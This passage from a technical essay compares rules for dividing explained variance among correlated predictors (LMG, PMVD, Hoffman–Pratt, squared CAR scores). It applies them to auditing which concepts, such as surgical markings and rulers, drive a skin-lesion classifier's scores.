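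Both patterns occur in real data. In *Association between Personality Traits and Sleep Quality in Young Korean Women*, five personality traits explained 5% of the variance in sleep quality. Of the explained variance, 38% was unique to a single trait and 62% was common to two or more. Conscientiousness was correlated with sleep quality but uniquely explained only 0.1% of its variance. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* reports a regression on gender, an intelligence test and a measure of visual sensitivity. Every common part involving gender was negative.

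Every combination of predictors has its own part, so p predictors have 2ᵖ − 1 parts, which is 7 for three predictors and 1,023 for ten. A list of nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, like the one Rane and colleagues used for their melanoma networks, would have 262,143. Nathans and colleagues think that interpreting the higher-order parts can be worth the effort. Grömping would rather put that effort into a better model than into more detail in a crude analysis. An auditor could instead report each concept's importance when added last, and a single figure for everything else. These still add up to R², although positive and negative parts can cancel out within the single figure.

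### Scoring concepts jointly or one at a time

A coefficient describes the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed, which may rarely happen when the concepts are strongly correlated. This is a drawback of reporting the coefficients 2 and 1, even though that may seem simpler if the auditor knows them.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, give an example. Their method extends CAVs to concepts that a network represents nonlinearly, and it estimates how much the output changes per unit of a concept. Suppose a model adds two inputs, y = x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Then x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀), so

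y = −9c₀ + 10c₁.

The coefficient of c₀ is −9, even though c₀ equals x₀ and the output y rises with x₀. This is because raising c₀ by 1 while c₁ stays fixed means raising x₀ by 1 and lowering x₁ by 10, which lowers y by 9. When the method scores each concept separately, c₀ gets 1 and c₁ gets about 1.09 (the paper prints 1.01, but its formula gives 1.1/1.01).

Shares of variance are less extreme here. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then y has variance 2 and the correlation between the concepts is 0.995. The squared coefficients of the standardised concepts are 81 and 101, and a mixed term of −180 cancels nearly all of that. But c₀ explains 50% of the variance alone and 40% when added after c₁, while c₁ explains 60% alone and 50% when added after c₀. The common part is only 10%, even though the concepts are almost identical, because x₁ can be recovered from the small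 difference between them. Highly correlated concepts therefore need not share most of the variance they explain.

Bai and colleagues also compared joint and separate scoring in a network that identifies 200 species of bird. For each photograph they ranked 112 attributes, such as the shape of the bill, and calculated what fraction of the bird's labelled attributes came in the top 30. Separate scoring put 98% of them in the top 30. Joint scoring put 31% there, barely more than the 27% or so expected from picking 30 attributes at random. The researchers concluded that separate scores agree better with human perception and adopted them.

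This experiment is weak evidence about which concepts the network used. The labels describe the bird, so if a network recognised a species by its bill alone, an accurate audit would score badly for omitting the other attributes. All photographs of a species also had the same labels, which makes many attributes strongly correlated and joint scores unstable. The experiment gives a good reason to distrust joint gradients for 112 correlated attributes, but it does not show that importance alone is the right thing to measure.

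### Should an unused concept get any credit?

When the score is 2 × marking, the ruler has a coefficient of zero. Its importance last is zero too, but it explains 25% of the variance alone. Feldman, who proposed a rule for dividing explained variance in 2005, required that a predictor with a zero coefficient get a zero share. This requirement is called exclusion, and the argument for it can be set out as follows:

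1. A concept deserves credit only for what it adds to the prediction of the score when the other concepts are known.
2. The list contains every concept on which the score depends.
3. The score is a weighted sum of the concepts, so a concept with a zero coefficient adds nothing when the others are known.
4. Such a concept therefore deserves no credit, and whatever it explains alone is due to its correlation with other concepts.

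The third premise can fail in a real network. If a ruler raises the score in some images and lowers it in others, its coefficient can be zero even though the network uses it. The second premise can also fail, for example if the auditor forgets to label markings. The ruler then stands in for them and gets a coefficient of 1 in the regression, so exclusion does not protect against a false positive.

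Grömping disputes the first premise with two causal diagrams, each with three predictors. In one, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃, and all three influence the response. If we delete the arrow from X₁ to the response, the coefficient of X₁ becomes zero, but X₁ still affects the response through the other two. The other diagram swaps X₁ and X₂, so X₂ influences X₁ and X₃. Deleting the arrow from X₁ to the response again makes its coefficient zero, but now changing X₁ does not affect the response. Both diagrams imply the same regression equation, so the analyst cannot tell from the regression which one is right. Grömping concludes that exclusion is reasonable for prediction but not for causal questions when the causal structure is unknown.

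Something similar can happen in a concept audit. Suppose a network's score is 2 × violet colour, and violet has a correlation of 0.5 with a second concept in the auditing dataset. The second concept explains 25% of the variance alone, but its coefficient is zero when violet is included. A zero share is right if the concept is "ruler" and rulers merely tend to appear in photographs that also contain violet ink. But if it is "surgical marking", the marking produces the violet, so drawing one on the skin will change the score. An auditor could therefore make surgical markings appear harmless by adding "violet colour" to the list of concepts.

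Political scientists raised the underlying issue much earlier. *Determining the Importance of an Independent Variable* (Lewis-Beck, 1974) argues for judging importance with an explicit causal model, which can count indirect effects and identify spurious ones. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) associates exclusion with prediction and its absence with explanation. This pairing does not fit audits neatly, because an auditor may want to explain either what the network computes from a photograph or how a clinic's habits affect the scores. Exclusion suits the first purpose better, as long as the list does not contain both a cause and its visible effect, such as markings and violet.

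### Measures that combine the two perspectives

Budescu in 1993, and Johnson and LeBreton in 2004, asked for a measure of importance that reflects what a predictor contributes alone, after all the others, and in combination with various subsets of them. There is a good case for this, since importance alone and importance after all the others can each miss something. In the classifier with score = 2 × marking − ruler, the ruler has zero importance alone, although it changes every score. Importance after all the others can almost vanish when concepts nearly duplicate each other. If the correlation in the running example were 0.95, the marking would contribute 4% when added after the ruler, and the ruler 1% when added after the marking, even though together they determine the score completely.

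The requirement does not set how much weight each perspective should have. Coleman lists it among the properties of both LMG and PMVD, two rules for dividing shared variance, but only PMVD satisfies exclusion. A rule can therefore meet the requirement and still give an unused concept a substantial share.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, want to rule that out. Their minimal axiom says that a variable's importance should be zero if and only if the variable is independent of the output given all the other variables. A concept must therefore get credit exactly when it carries information about the output that the other concepts don't, so an unused concept gets none. This extends exclusion beyond weighted sums. The axiom doesn't specify the size of a nonzero importance because, like Du and colleagues,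 they think that the size depends on the purpose.

They mainly criticize the Shapley value. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an output that depends on only one of them. The unused feature explains 36% of the output's variance by itself and none when added after the other feature, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 18%. Their estimates also gave it nonzero importance.

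The axiom is less minimal than its name suggests, since it rules out both importance alone and Shapley values. Reyero Lobo and colleagues base it on the widely shared idea that a feature is important if predictions get worse without it. But this idea doesn't specify which other features are available. Removing the ruler from a model that has no other concept also makes its predictions worse, so the idea supports the axiom only if we assume all the other features remain.

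The axiom also requires that no variable be an exact function of the others, and a list of concepts can easily violate this. If every patient has exactly one of nine diagnoses, any eight labels determine the ninth. Each diagnosis then has an importance last of zero, even if the network's score depends only on the diagnosis. Coleman recommends treating the labels for a single categorical variable as one predictor, which here would give "diagnosis" a single importance.

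An auditor looking for shortcuts should also apply the axiom to the network's score, asking whether a concept helps to predict that score rather than the true label. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are interested in scientific discovery and treat a model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model itself. *Null importance* (2026) gives an example from tumour classification. One method, which follows how the predicted probabilities change with the inputs, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin. Another tested whether beta-catenin was informative about tumour type given the other features, and detected nothing. The results are compatible because a model can respond strongly to a protein whose information is redundant.

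### Which kind of importance an auditor wants

Grömping reviews three kinds of importance that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished in 1982. Theoretical importance is the effect of a one-unit change in a predictor, given by its ordinary coefficient. Level importance is how much the predictor contributes to the average response, given by that coefficient multiplied by the predictor's average. Dispersion importance concerns differences between cases, and Achen measured it by the standardised coefficient.

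For the running example, it helps to code each concept as 1 when present and 0 when absent. The score is then −1.5 + 5 × marking + 2.5 × ruler, and each concept is present in a fifth of the images:

| Kind of importance | Marking | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical: change in score when the concept is added | 5 | 2.5 |
| Level: average contribution to the score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dispersion: coefficient with concept and score both standardised | 0.76 | 0.38 |

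The marking is twice as important as the ruler on every line, but only because the two are equally common. Suppose a clinic lays a ruler next to every lesion. The ruler's theoretical importance is still 2.5, and its level importance rises to 2.5. Its dispersion importance falls to zero, because something present in every image cannot explain why scores differ. But an unmarked lesion now scores 1 instead of −1.5, so with a threshold of 0 the classifier would diagnose melanoma in every patient. An auditor who relied on shares of variance would attribute none of this change to the ruler.

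Achen thought that dispersion importance was seldom of interest, and Lewis-Beck and Skalaban (1990), in *The R-Squared*, quote his verdict that R² "measures nothing of serious importance". This criticism has some force for shortcuts, because an auditor who wants to know whether ink can change a diagnosis needs theoretical importance. The experiment that photographed lesions with and without ink came close to measuring it. Coefficients depend on units, however, so the coefficient for age changes if the auditor counts in decades instead of years. This is less of a problem for concepts that are simply present or absent.

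Level importance adds up even when concepts are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, with no mixed term. Markings and rulers together raise the average score by 1.5 compared with photographs that have neither, and markings account for exactly two thirds of this. But the calculation only works for concepts with a natural zero, such as the absence of a ruler, and a patient's age has none.

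Dispersion matters when the auditor wants to know why the network ranks one patient above another. If a ruler adds 2.5 to every score, the clinic can raise the threshold by 2.5 and get the same diagnoses. But if the ruler appears in only some photographs, no single threshold will undo its effect. Most statisticians who study dispersion importance divide up the explained variance instead of using Achen's standardised coefficients, so they need a rule for the part that correlated concepts share.

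## Rules for dividing the shared variance

The simplest rule is sequential allocation. The auditor enters the concepts into the regression one at a time, in a fixed order, and credits each with the additional variance it explains. These amounts are labeled Type I sums of squares in statistics software. In the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 and the score has a variance of 7. If the marking enters first, it gets 6.25 of that variance, or 89%, and the ruler gets the remaining 11%. If the ruler enters first, it gets 57% and the marking gets 43%.

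The shares add up to 100% in either order, but the order changes which concept gets the larger share. Grömping warns that a built-in function in R, a widely used statistics program, reports these amounts, so two auditors who enter the same concepts in different orders will get different percentages.

Some concepts have a natural order. A patient's sex comes before their body mass index, and an auditor who enters sex first credits it with all the variance the two share. This makes sense if the auditor wants to know how much the scores differ between the sexes for any reason. Markings and rulers have no such order, and Grömping considers sequential allocation unacceptable in such cases.

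Some researchers let software choose the order by entering the strongest predictor first. Suppose the score is marking + ruler, again with a correlation of 0.5. Whichever concept enters first gets 75% of the credit and the other gets 25%. If the marking explains slightly more of the variance in one sample of images, it enters first and gets three times as much credit as the ruler, although the network gives them equal weight.

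### LMG: averaging over all orders

If no order is better than another, the auditor can average over all of them. This rule takes the name LMG from Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. For p concepts there are p! orders, and

LMG share = (1/p!) × sum over all orders of (R² after the concept enters − R² before it enters).

With two concepts, each comes first in one order and last in the other, so its share is the average of its importance alone and its importance last. For coefficients a and b and correlation ρ, the concept with coefficient a gets

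½(a² + 2abρ + b²ρ²) + ½a²(1 − ρ²) = a² + abρ + ½ρ²(b² − a²).

The formula gives each concept its own term and half of the mixed term, then moves some variance from the concept with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller. The marking gets 4 + 1 − 0.375 = 4.625, which is 66% of 7, and the ruler gets 1 + 1 + 0.375 = 2.375, or 34%.

This transfer grows with the correlation. At 0.95, LMG gives the marking 52% and the ruler 48%, although the coefficients are still 2 and 1. The shares approach 50% each as the correlation approaches 1. In the 2007 article, Grömping defends this as a reasonable precaution, since the data cannot distinguish perfectly correlated predictors. The defence is weaker when the auditor already knows the network's coefficients.

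LMG also gives credit to concepts that the network does not use. If the score is 2 × marking, the ruler explains ρ² of the variance when it enters first and none when it enters last, so LMG gives it the average, ρ²/2. That is 12.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and 40.5% at 0.9. An auditor who reported that rulers account for 40.5% of this network's score would have a false positive. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats such credit as a fundamental problem and rejects this kind of Shapley measure because of it.

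Dropping unused concepts before dividing the variance doesn't prevent a concept with almost no effect from getting a large share. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* gives an example with the output x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₂ is independent of both. x₃ barely affects the output, but its share is 20.3%. In a real audit, the estimated coefficient of an unused concept is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor would need a threshold for dropping concepts, and a concept just above it could still get a large share.

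Grömping's causal argument against exclusion supports LMG. But at a correlation of 0.5, LMG gives a concept with a zero coefficient 12.5% whether the concept affects the score through another concept, as surgical markings do through violet colour, or merely appears in the same photographs as the other concept. This share protects the auditor from being completely wrong about the causal structure, but it does not estimate the concept's effect under either structure.

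Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, also prove that a concept's correlations with the others do not by themselves give it a larger average share under LMG. When they hold the correlations among p predictors fixed and average the shares over all possible directions of the response, every predictor gets 1/p. They describe LMG as the measure researchers generally regard as most plausible, and use it as the benchmark for faster methods, such as relative weights, that replace correlated predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins.

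### A rule with many inventors

Researchers in several fields arrived at LMG separately. Kruskal made it better known in 1987 under the name "averaging over orderings", although he preferred a slightly different version. In 1991, Chevan and Sutherland proposed "hierarchical partitioning", which applies the same average to other measures of fit and became popular in ecology. Budescu reached the same shares in *Dominance Analysis* (1993), written for psychologists. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin derived them again from game theory, and market researchers adopted the result as "Shapley value regression".

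In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for dividing earnings among players who earn more together than apart. His rule, now called the Shapley value, gives each player the average of what they add to the group's earnings over all the orders in which the players could join. Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning is the same calculation, with predictors as the players and the fit of the regression as the earnings.

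The idea may have kept disappearing partly because it requires so much computation. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) suggests that this is why the 1980 proposal attracted little attention. Ten predictors require 1,024 regressions, counting the one with no predictors, and each additional predictor doubles the number.

Averaging over orders has been rediscovered repeatedly, which shows that it is a natural idea but is weak evidence that every order should count equally. Grömping calls the original justification ad hoc, and wrote in 2015 that nobody had worked out what the game-theoretic axioms mean statistically. Concepts, unlike players who cooperate in a game, can't reasonably demand a fair share of the proceeds, so an auditor needs some other reason to divide the variance this way.

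Dominance analysis also compares concepts in pairs. One concept has complete dominance over another if it adds more to every possible set of the remaining concepts, and general dominance if its LMG share is larger. A concept can therefore have the larger share and still add less than the other once certain remaining concepts are known. Dominance analysis also reports a joint contribution, which is a concept's importance alone minus its LMG share. In the running example, the marking and the ruler each have a joint contribution of 23%, half of the common part of 46%. Grömping recommends reporting joint contributions beside LMG shares, which would show how much of each share depends on the rule.

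### PMVD: giving some orders more weight

Feldman wanted a rule that gives nothing to a predictor with a zero coefficient. His solution, proportional marginal variance decomposition or PMVD, still averages over orders but gives them unequal weights. With two concepts, the weight of an order is inversely proportional to the variance that the last concept adds. The ruler adds 0.75 when it comes last and the marking adds 3, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.75 to 1/3, or 4 to 1. The marking therefore gets

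0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6,

which is 80% of 7, and the ruler gets 20%.

To derive the general formula, write the weight of the order in which the concept with coefficient a comes first:

a²(1 − ρ²) / [a²(1 − ρ²) + b²(1 − ρ²)] = a²/(a² + b²).

Multiplying the concept's importance alone by this weight, multiplying its importance last by the weight of the other order, and adding the results gives

PMVD amount = a² + [a²/(a² + b²)] × 2abρ.

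PMVD thus divides the mixed term in proportion to the concepts' own terms. The first concept's share of the total variance, a² + b² + 2abρ, is then a²/(a² + b²), which does not contain the correlation. The marking's share is 80% in both datasets of 1,000 images, whether its correlation with the ruler is 0.5 or 0. This would be useful in an audit, because the share would depend less on which photographs the auditor collected. But Grömping notes that the property does not hold for three or more predictors.

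With more concepts, the auditor adds them one at a time in a given order and, after each one except the last, calculates how much more variance the remaining concepts would jointly explain. The order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of these amounts. Orders that begin with strong predictors and end with weak ones therefore get large weights. Grömping calculated the weights for three predictors with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, where neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.5 and the first and third 0.25. The order from largest to smallest coefficient got 83% of the weight, compared with 17% under LMG.

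PMVD gives zero weight to any order in which an unused concept comes before a used one, so the unused ruler's share is 0% at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. A nearly unused concept's share is close to zero. In the example with a coefficient of 0.001, a version of PMVD that also works for nonlinear functions reduces the third input's share from 20.3% to 0.00005%.

Feldman (2007), in *A Theory of Attribution*, shows how closely the two rules are related. He assumes that a share is an average over orders and sets three conditions for the weights:

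- Adding a factor that has no joint effects with the others must not change the relative probabilities of their orders.
- The weight of an order may depend only on what the sets of factors in it contribute, and not on the factors' names.
- The weight must be a sum or a product of separate terms, one for each position in the order.

Only LMG's equal weights and PMVD's weights meet all three conditions. When a factor explains some variance in some orders but adds nothing when it enters last, LMG gives it some credit and PMVD gives it none. If we accept Feldman's conditions, the choice between LMG and PMVD therefore depends only on whether an unused but correlated concept should get credit.

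Not all of the conditions are compelling. Feldman justifies the third by saying that it limits complexity, which is convenient but has little bearing on importance. The assumption that shares are averages over orders also rules out the Hoffman–Pratt rule from the start.

Feldman interprets the weight of an order as the probability that it ranks the factors correctly by importance. A factor's PMVD share is then the probability that it is the most important, so there would be an 80% chance that the marking matters more than the ruler. This interpretation does not suit the running example, because the auditor knows the function exactly and can be uncertain only about what "important" means.

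PMVD shares can be unstable when correlations are high. Feldman shows that with two concepts, a concept's share is the variance it adds when entered last, divided by the sum of that amount for both concepts. In the running example, the marking's share is 3/3.75, or 80%. At a correlation of 0.95, both amounts are small and hard to estimate. At a correlation of 1, 2 × marking + ruler and 3 × marking fit the data equally well, but the marking's share would be 80% under the first formula and 100% under the second.

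### The Hoffman–Pratt rule

Perhaps the most obvious way to divide the mixed term is in half. Hoffman proposed a rule that does this in 1960, in an article on clinical judgment, and Pratt defended it with a set of axioms in 1987. A concept's share of the total variance is its coefficient, with both concept and score standardised, multiplied by its correlation with the score. For two concepts, the amount is

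a × (a + bρ) = a² + abρ.

The marking gets 5, or 71%, and the ruler gets 2, or 29%. This is the LMG formula without the transfer from the stronger concept to the weaker. The auditor needs only one regression, however many concepts there are. An unused concept gets exactly zero.

The drawback is that shares can be negative. Suppose the score is 2 × marking − 0.5 × ruler and the correlation is still 0.5. The variance is 4 + 0.25 − 1 = 3.25. Rulers lower the score, but they tend to appear with markings, which raise it by more, so the ruler's correlation with the score is positive. Because the ruler's coefficient is negative and its correlation is positive, it gets −0.25, or −8% of the variance, and the marking gets 3.5, or 108%. LMG gives the marking 93% and the ruler 7%, and PMVD gives them 94% and 6%.

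The Hoffman–Pratt rule can give a concept a negative share, and it is hard to say what −8% of a decision would be. A share of zero can be more misleading, because it looks normal. In the classifier with score = 2 × marking − ruler, the rule gives the ruler 0% even though the ruler lowers the score, because the two are uncorrelated. Grömping rejects the rule because of its negative shares, as Darlington did in 1968. The rule's current supporters agree that a negative share is abnormal and that one should find its cause before drawing conclusions about importance.

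Pratt's axioms nevertheless have some appeal. One requires that recoding a group of predictors without losing information not change the group's importance relative to the others. Suppose two people label the markings and almost always agree. The auditor can enter both sets of labels, or the first set and the difference between the two. Both versions contain the same information, and the network is the same. But LMG gives the ruler about 34% when the auditor uses the difference and about 26% with both sets of labels, because either set can then enter before the ruler. The Hoffman–Pratt rule gives the ruler 29% in both versions.

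Grömping replies that recoding also changes how the predictors in the group correlate with those outside it, so their total share may reasonably change. The correlations do change, but in the example it is odd for the ruler to lose credit because the auditor recorded the markings differently.

Another of Pratt's axioms concerns predictors that all have the same effect and the same correlation with one another. If we sum m of them into one predictor and n into another, their importances should be in the ratio m to n. Grömping finds this plausible only when the original predictors are uncorrelated. Only the Hoffman–Pratt rule satisfies both axioms.

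Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018), in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, argue that Grömping's criticism has several flaws. In their view, Pratt's measure is the only one in Grömping's review that combines a theoretically based definition of importance with a simple way to estimate it. They are right that LMG began without such a definition. But a rule that follows from reasonable axioms can still be unsuitable for a particular purpose. An auditor looking for shortcuts can hardly accept a rule that may give zero credit to a concept the network uses.

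### How far apart the rules are

The table applies all the rules to the same known function, 2 × marking + ruler. For comparison, it includes importance last, which leaves part of the variance unallocated. The last two columns show how much credit the ruler gets when the score is 2 × marking and the ruler is unused.

| Rule | Marking | Ruler | Unused ruler, correlation 0.5 | Unused ruler, correlation 0.9 |
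|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance last | 43% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Sequential, ruler first | 43% | 57% | 25% | 81% |
| LMG | 66% | 34% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| PMVD | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Sequential, marking first | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The marking's share ranges from 43% to 89% depending on the rule, even with no uncertainty about the network or the data. The ranking is more stable, since the marking comes first under every rule except sequential allocation with the ruler entered first.

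Grömping's 2015 review lists the requirements that statisticians have proposed and which rules meet them. These are the ones that separate the four rules, together with the requirement that the shares add up:

| Requirement | Sequential | LMG | PMVD | Hoffman–Pratt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to the explained variance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No share is negative | yes | yes | yes | no |
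| The order of the list does not matter (anonymity) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero coefficient means zero share (exclusion) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nonzero coefficient means nonzero share (inclusion) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recoding a group leaves its total share unchanged | no | no | no | yes |

PMVD meets the most requirements, but people disagree about which ones are desirable. Grömping regards the first two as indispensable and exclusion as optional.

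PMVD's shares are also harder to estimate. For the 2007 article, Grömping simulated data with four predictors, varying the coefficients, the correlations and how much of the variance the predictors explained. Each setting had 500 samples of 100 or 1,000 observations. PMVD shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the correlations were positive, and sometimes when they were strongly negative. They varied slightly less than LMG shares at moderate negative correlations, and very little for predictors with a coefficient of zero.

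Grömping concluded that LMG is preferable in terms of variability, but that anyone who considers exclusion essential has to use PMVD and accept the extra variation. A US patent also restricted the use of PMVD, so Grömping's free software offered it only to users outside the United States.

The 2015 review compares the rules on real data, from 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. The response is an index of fertility. Two of the five predictors describe army recruits: the percentage with more than the minimum education and the percentage with the best mark in an army examination. The others are the percentage of men in agricultural jobs, the percentage of Catholics and infant mortality. Together they explain 50.2% of the variance, which the rules divide as follows:

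| Rule | Education | Examination | Catholic | Agriculture | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, in one order | 12.4% | 72.5% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 0.6% |
| Sequential, in the reverse order | 73.8% | 2.6% | 19.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| LMG | 45.9% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 59.2% | 25.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| PMVD | 64.0% | 23.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Reversing the order changes the examination's share from 72.5% to 2.6%. The other three rules all put education first and the examination second, and they differ by at most about two percentage points on the remaining predictors. They differ mainly in the size of education's lead, which is small under LMG, while under PMVD education's share is almost three times the examination's. These percentages are shares of only the explained half of the variance in fertility, so education's 45.9% under LMG is 23%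 of the total.

### From scores to decisions

Variance is a natural measure for a score, but a diagnostic network usually turns its score into a probability and then into a yes or no. An auditor who wants to explain the decisions can use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a "yes" from a weighted sum of the concepts. Ordinary R² is not designed for logistic regression or other generalised linear models, such as those for counts, so the auditor needs another measure of fit to divide.

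Acemoglu and colleagues propose the Kullback–Leibler R². For yes-or-no outcomes it equals an older measure by McFadden:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of a model with no concepts).

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all images, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual outcome. This R² is 0 when the concepts don't help predict the outcome and 1 when they predict every outcome with certainty, and it cannot fall when the auditor adds a concept. The auditor then averages each concept's contribution over all orders, as in LMG.

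The choice of measure affects which percentages the auditor can report. Acemoglu and colleagues analysed how often people visited a doctor, using nine predictors that together accounted for 22.1% of the uncertainty. The number of days on which illness had reduced a person's activity accounted for 12.5% of the total uncertainty, or 57% of the explained part. McFadden's measure also attributed 57% of the explained part to this predictor, but gave it only 8.8% overall. That 8.8% is not a share of the total uncertainty, because McFadden's measure cannot reach 1 for counts, even with a perfect model, as it can for yes-or-no outcomes. Some software divides the log-likelihood itself, which has no fixed upper limit and so cannot give a percentage of the total.

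With this method, an explanation of the skin classifier's decisions can differ from an explanation of its scores. Suppose the classifier diagnoses melanoma when the score is above 0. In the dataset with correlation 0.5, every image with a marking, a ruler or both has a positive score, so the decision treats the two concepts identically. Each alone has an R² of 0.56, the two together have an R² of 1, and LMG gives them 50% each.

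If the threshold is raised to 2, an image with only a ruler scores too low at 1, so the diagnosis is melanoma exactly when there is a marking. The marking alone now has an R² of 1 and the ruler alone has 0.21, so LMG gives the marking 89% and the ruler 11%. The network's score is the same at both thresholds, and LMG gave the marking 66% of the credit for it. Anyone describing a concept's share of "the decision" must therefore specify whether they mean the score or the diagnosis, and for the diagnosis the threshold matters as much as the rule for dividing the variance.

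### Doubts about relative importance

Some statisticians doubt that any of these percentages are worth calculating. Ehrenberg published a short comment titled "The Unimportance of Relative Importance" in 1990, and Stufken and Christensen both expressed reservations in discussions of hierarchical partitioning in 1992. Grömping, who did much to make the methods available, shares some of these doubts. In the 2015 review, Grömping describes all the measures as heuristic and predicts that statisticians will never agree on a single way to divide importance among correlated predictors. Grömping thinks a model of how the predictors cause one another and the response would be far more useful than any division of R².

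Grömping also warns against using shares to predict the results of an intervention, because an intervention can change the correlations as well as the predictor. In the running example, if a clinic stopped using rulers, the score would be 2 × marking plus a constant, and its variance would fall from 7 to 4. This is a reduction of 43%, but LMG gives the ruler 34%, the Hoffman–Pratt rule 29% and PMVD 20%. If the clinic kept the rulers but stopped marking the skin, the variance would fall from 7 to 1, a reduction of 86%. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because each intervention removes the whole mixed term, so no set of shares that adds up to 100% could predict both.

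Grömping still finds the shares useful when there is no agreed causal model, because predictors with large shares are natural candidates for an intervention. An auditor could likewise start with the concept that has the largest share and test it by photographing lesions with and without it.

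## Replacing correlated concepts with uncorrelated stand-ins

When concepts are uncorrelated, the usual rules all divide the credit the same way. Some statisticians therefore replace correlated concepts with uncorrelated variables that resemble them, divide the variance among these stand-ins, and transfer the credit back to the original concepts. This avoids dividing the mixed term directly. Researchers who study neural networks use related methods to separate concepts within a layer. In both fields, the result is hard to interpret if a stand-in no longer means the same thing as the concept it replaces.

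### The nearest uncorrelated variables

There are infinitely many ways to make two concepts uncorrelated. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps the marking as it is and subtracts from the ruler whatever the marking predicts. This gives the same result as sequential allocation with the marking first, with 89% of the variance going to the marking and 11% to what remains of the ruler. Another way is to use principal components, which for two standardised concepts are their sum and their difference. In the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler and a correlation of 0.5, the sum would get 96% of the variance and the difference 4%, but each of these mixes the two concepts.

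Gibson in 1962 and R. M. Johnson in 1966 chose the uncorrelated variables that are closest to the originals. If every variable is standardised, the average squared difference between a concept and its stand-in is 2 − 2 × (their correlation). The closest set is therefore also the one with the highest total correlation between concepts and stand-ins. The solution is

Z = X·R^(−1/2),

where X is the table of standardised concepts, with one row per image, and R is the table of correlations between them. R^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that gives R when multiplied by itself, and R^(−1/2) is its inverse. At a correlation of 0.5, this gives

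marking's stand-in = 1.115 × marking − 0.299 × ruler
ruler's stand-in = 1.115 × ruler − 0.299 × marking.

The marking's stand-in is 2.38 for an image with only a marking, 1.63 for one with both a marking and a ruler, −0.41 for one with neither, and −1.16 for one with only a ruler. Its value therefore depends on rulers as well as markings.

The score is 2.19 × (marking's stand-in) + 1.48 × (ruler's stand-in). Because the stand-ins are uncorrelated, its variance of 7 is 2.19² + 1.48² = 4.80 + 2.20, with no mixed term.

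### Squared CAR scores

The simplest way to assign credit to the original concepts is to give each one all of its stand-in's credit, which is 69% for the marking and 31% for the ruler. Zuber and Strimmer (2011), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, call the correlation between a stand-in and the response a CAR score, short for "correlation-adjusted correlation". The squared CAR scores add up to R² and are never negative. Grömping shows that these squared scores are the same as Gibson's measure from half a century earlier.

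For two concepts with coefficients a and b and correlation ρ, three of the rules differ only in how far the stronger concept leads the weaker one:

| Rule | Lead of the stronger concept | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman–Pratt | a² − b² | 3 |
| Squared CAR scores | (a² − b²) × √(1 − ρ²) | 2.60 |
| LMG | (a² − b²) × (1 − ρ²) | 2.25 |

Squared CAR scores thus reduce the lead as the correlation grows, but less than LMG does. They also give an unused concept less credit than LMG does. If the score is 2 × marking, the unused ruler gets 7% at a correlation of 0.5 and 28% at 0.9, compared with 12.5% and 40.5% under LMG.

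Zuber and Strimmer think it makes "perfect sense" to give an unused variable some credit, because it carries information about the response and may help predict it. They wanted to select useful predictors from large sets of genetic measurements. In one simulation, ten of the 40 predictors mattered, and each pair of those ten had a correlation of 0.9. With 50 observations, CAR scores correctly selected 8.5 of the ten on average and wrongly selected 0.6 others. The lasso, a popular method that sets many coefficients to zero, correctly selected 3.3 and wrongly selected 3.3.

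The unused predictors in that simulation were uncorrelated with the used ones, so it did not test for the false positives that worry auditors. Another simulation had eight predictors, three of them used, with correlations between used and unused ones. With 50 observations and little noise, ranking by CAR scores wrongly selected an average of 1.2 unused predictors, compared with 0.7 for ranking by partial correlation, which measures a predictor's relation to the response after accounting for all the others. Both methods found all three used predictors.

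Squared CAR scores can also miss a concept that the network uses. If the network's score is 2 × marking − 0.54 × ruler and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, the ruler's stand-in is uncorrelated with the score, so the ruler gets practically no credit. According to Grömping's review, all the non-negative decompositions give every used predictor a nonzero share, but this example is an exception.

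The main objection is that a stand-in may be a poor substitute for its original. In the running example, each stand-in has a correlation of 0.97 with its original, but this falls to 0.81 when the two concepts have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. As the two concepts become identical, it approaches 0.71, and each stand-in becomes equally correlated with both concepts. With ten nearly identical concepts, the correlation between a stand-in and its original would be only about 0.32.

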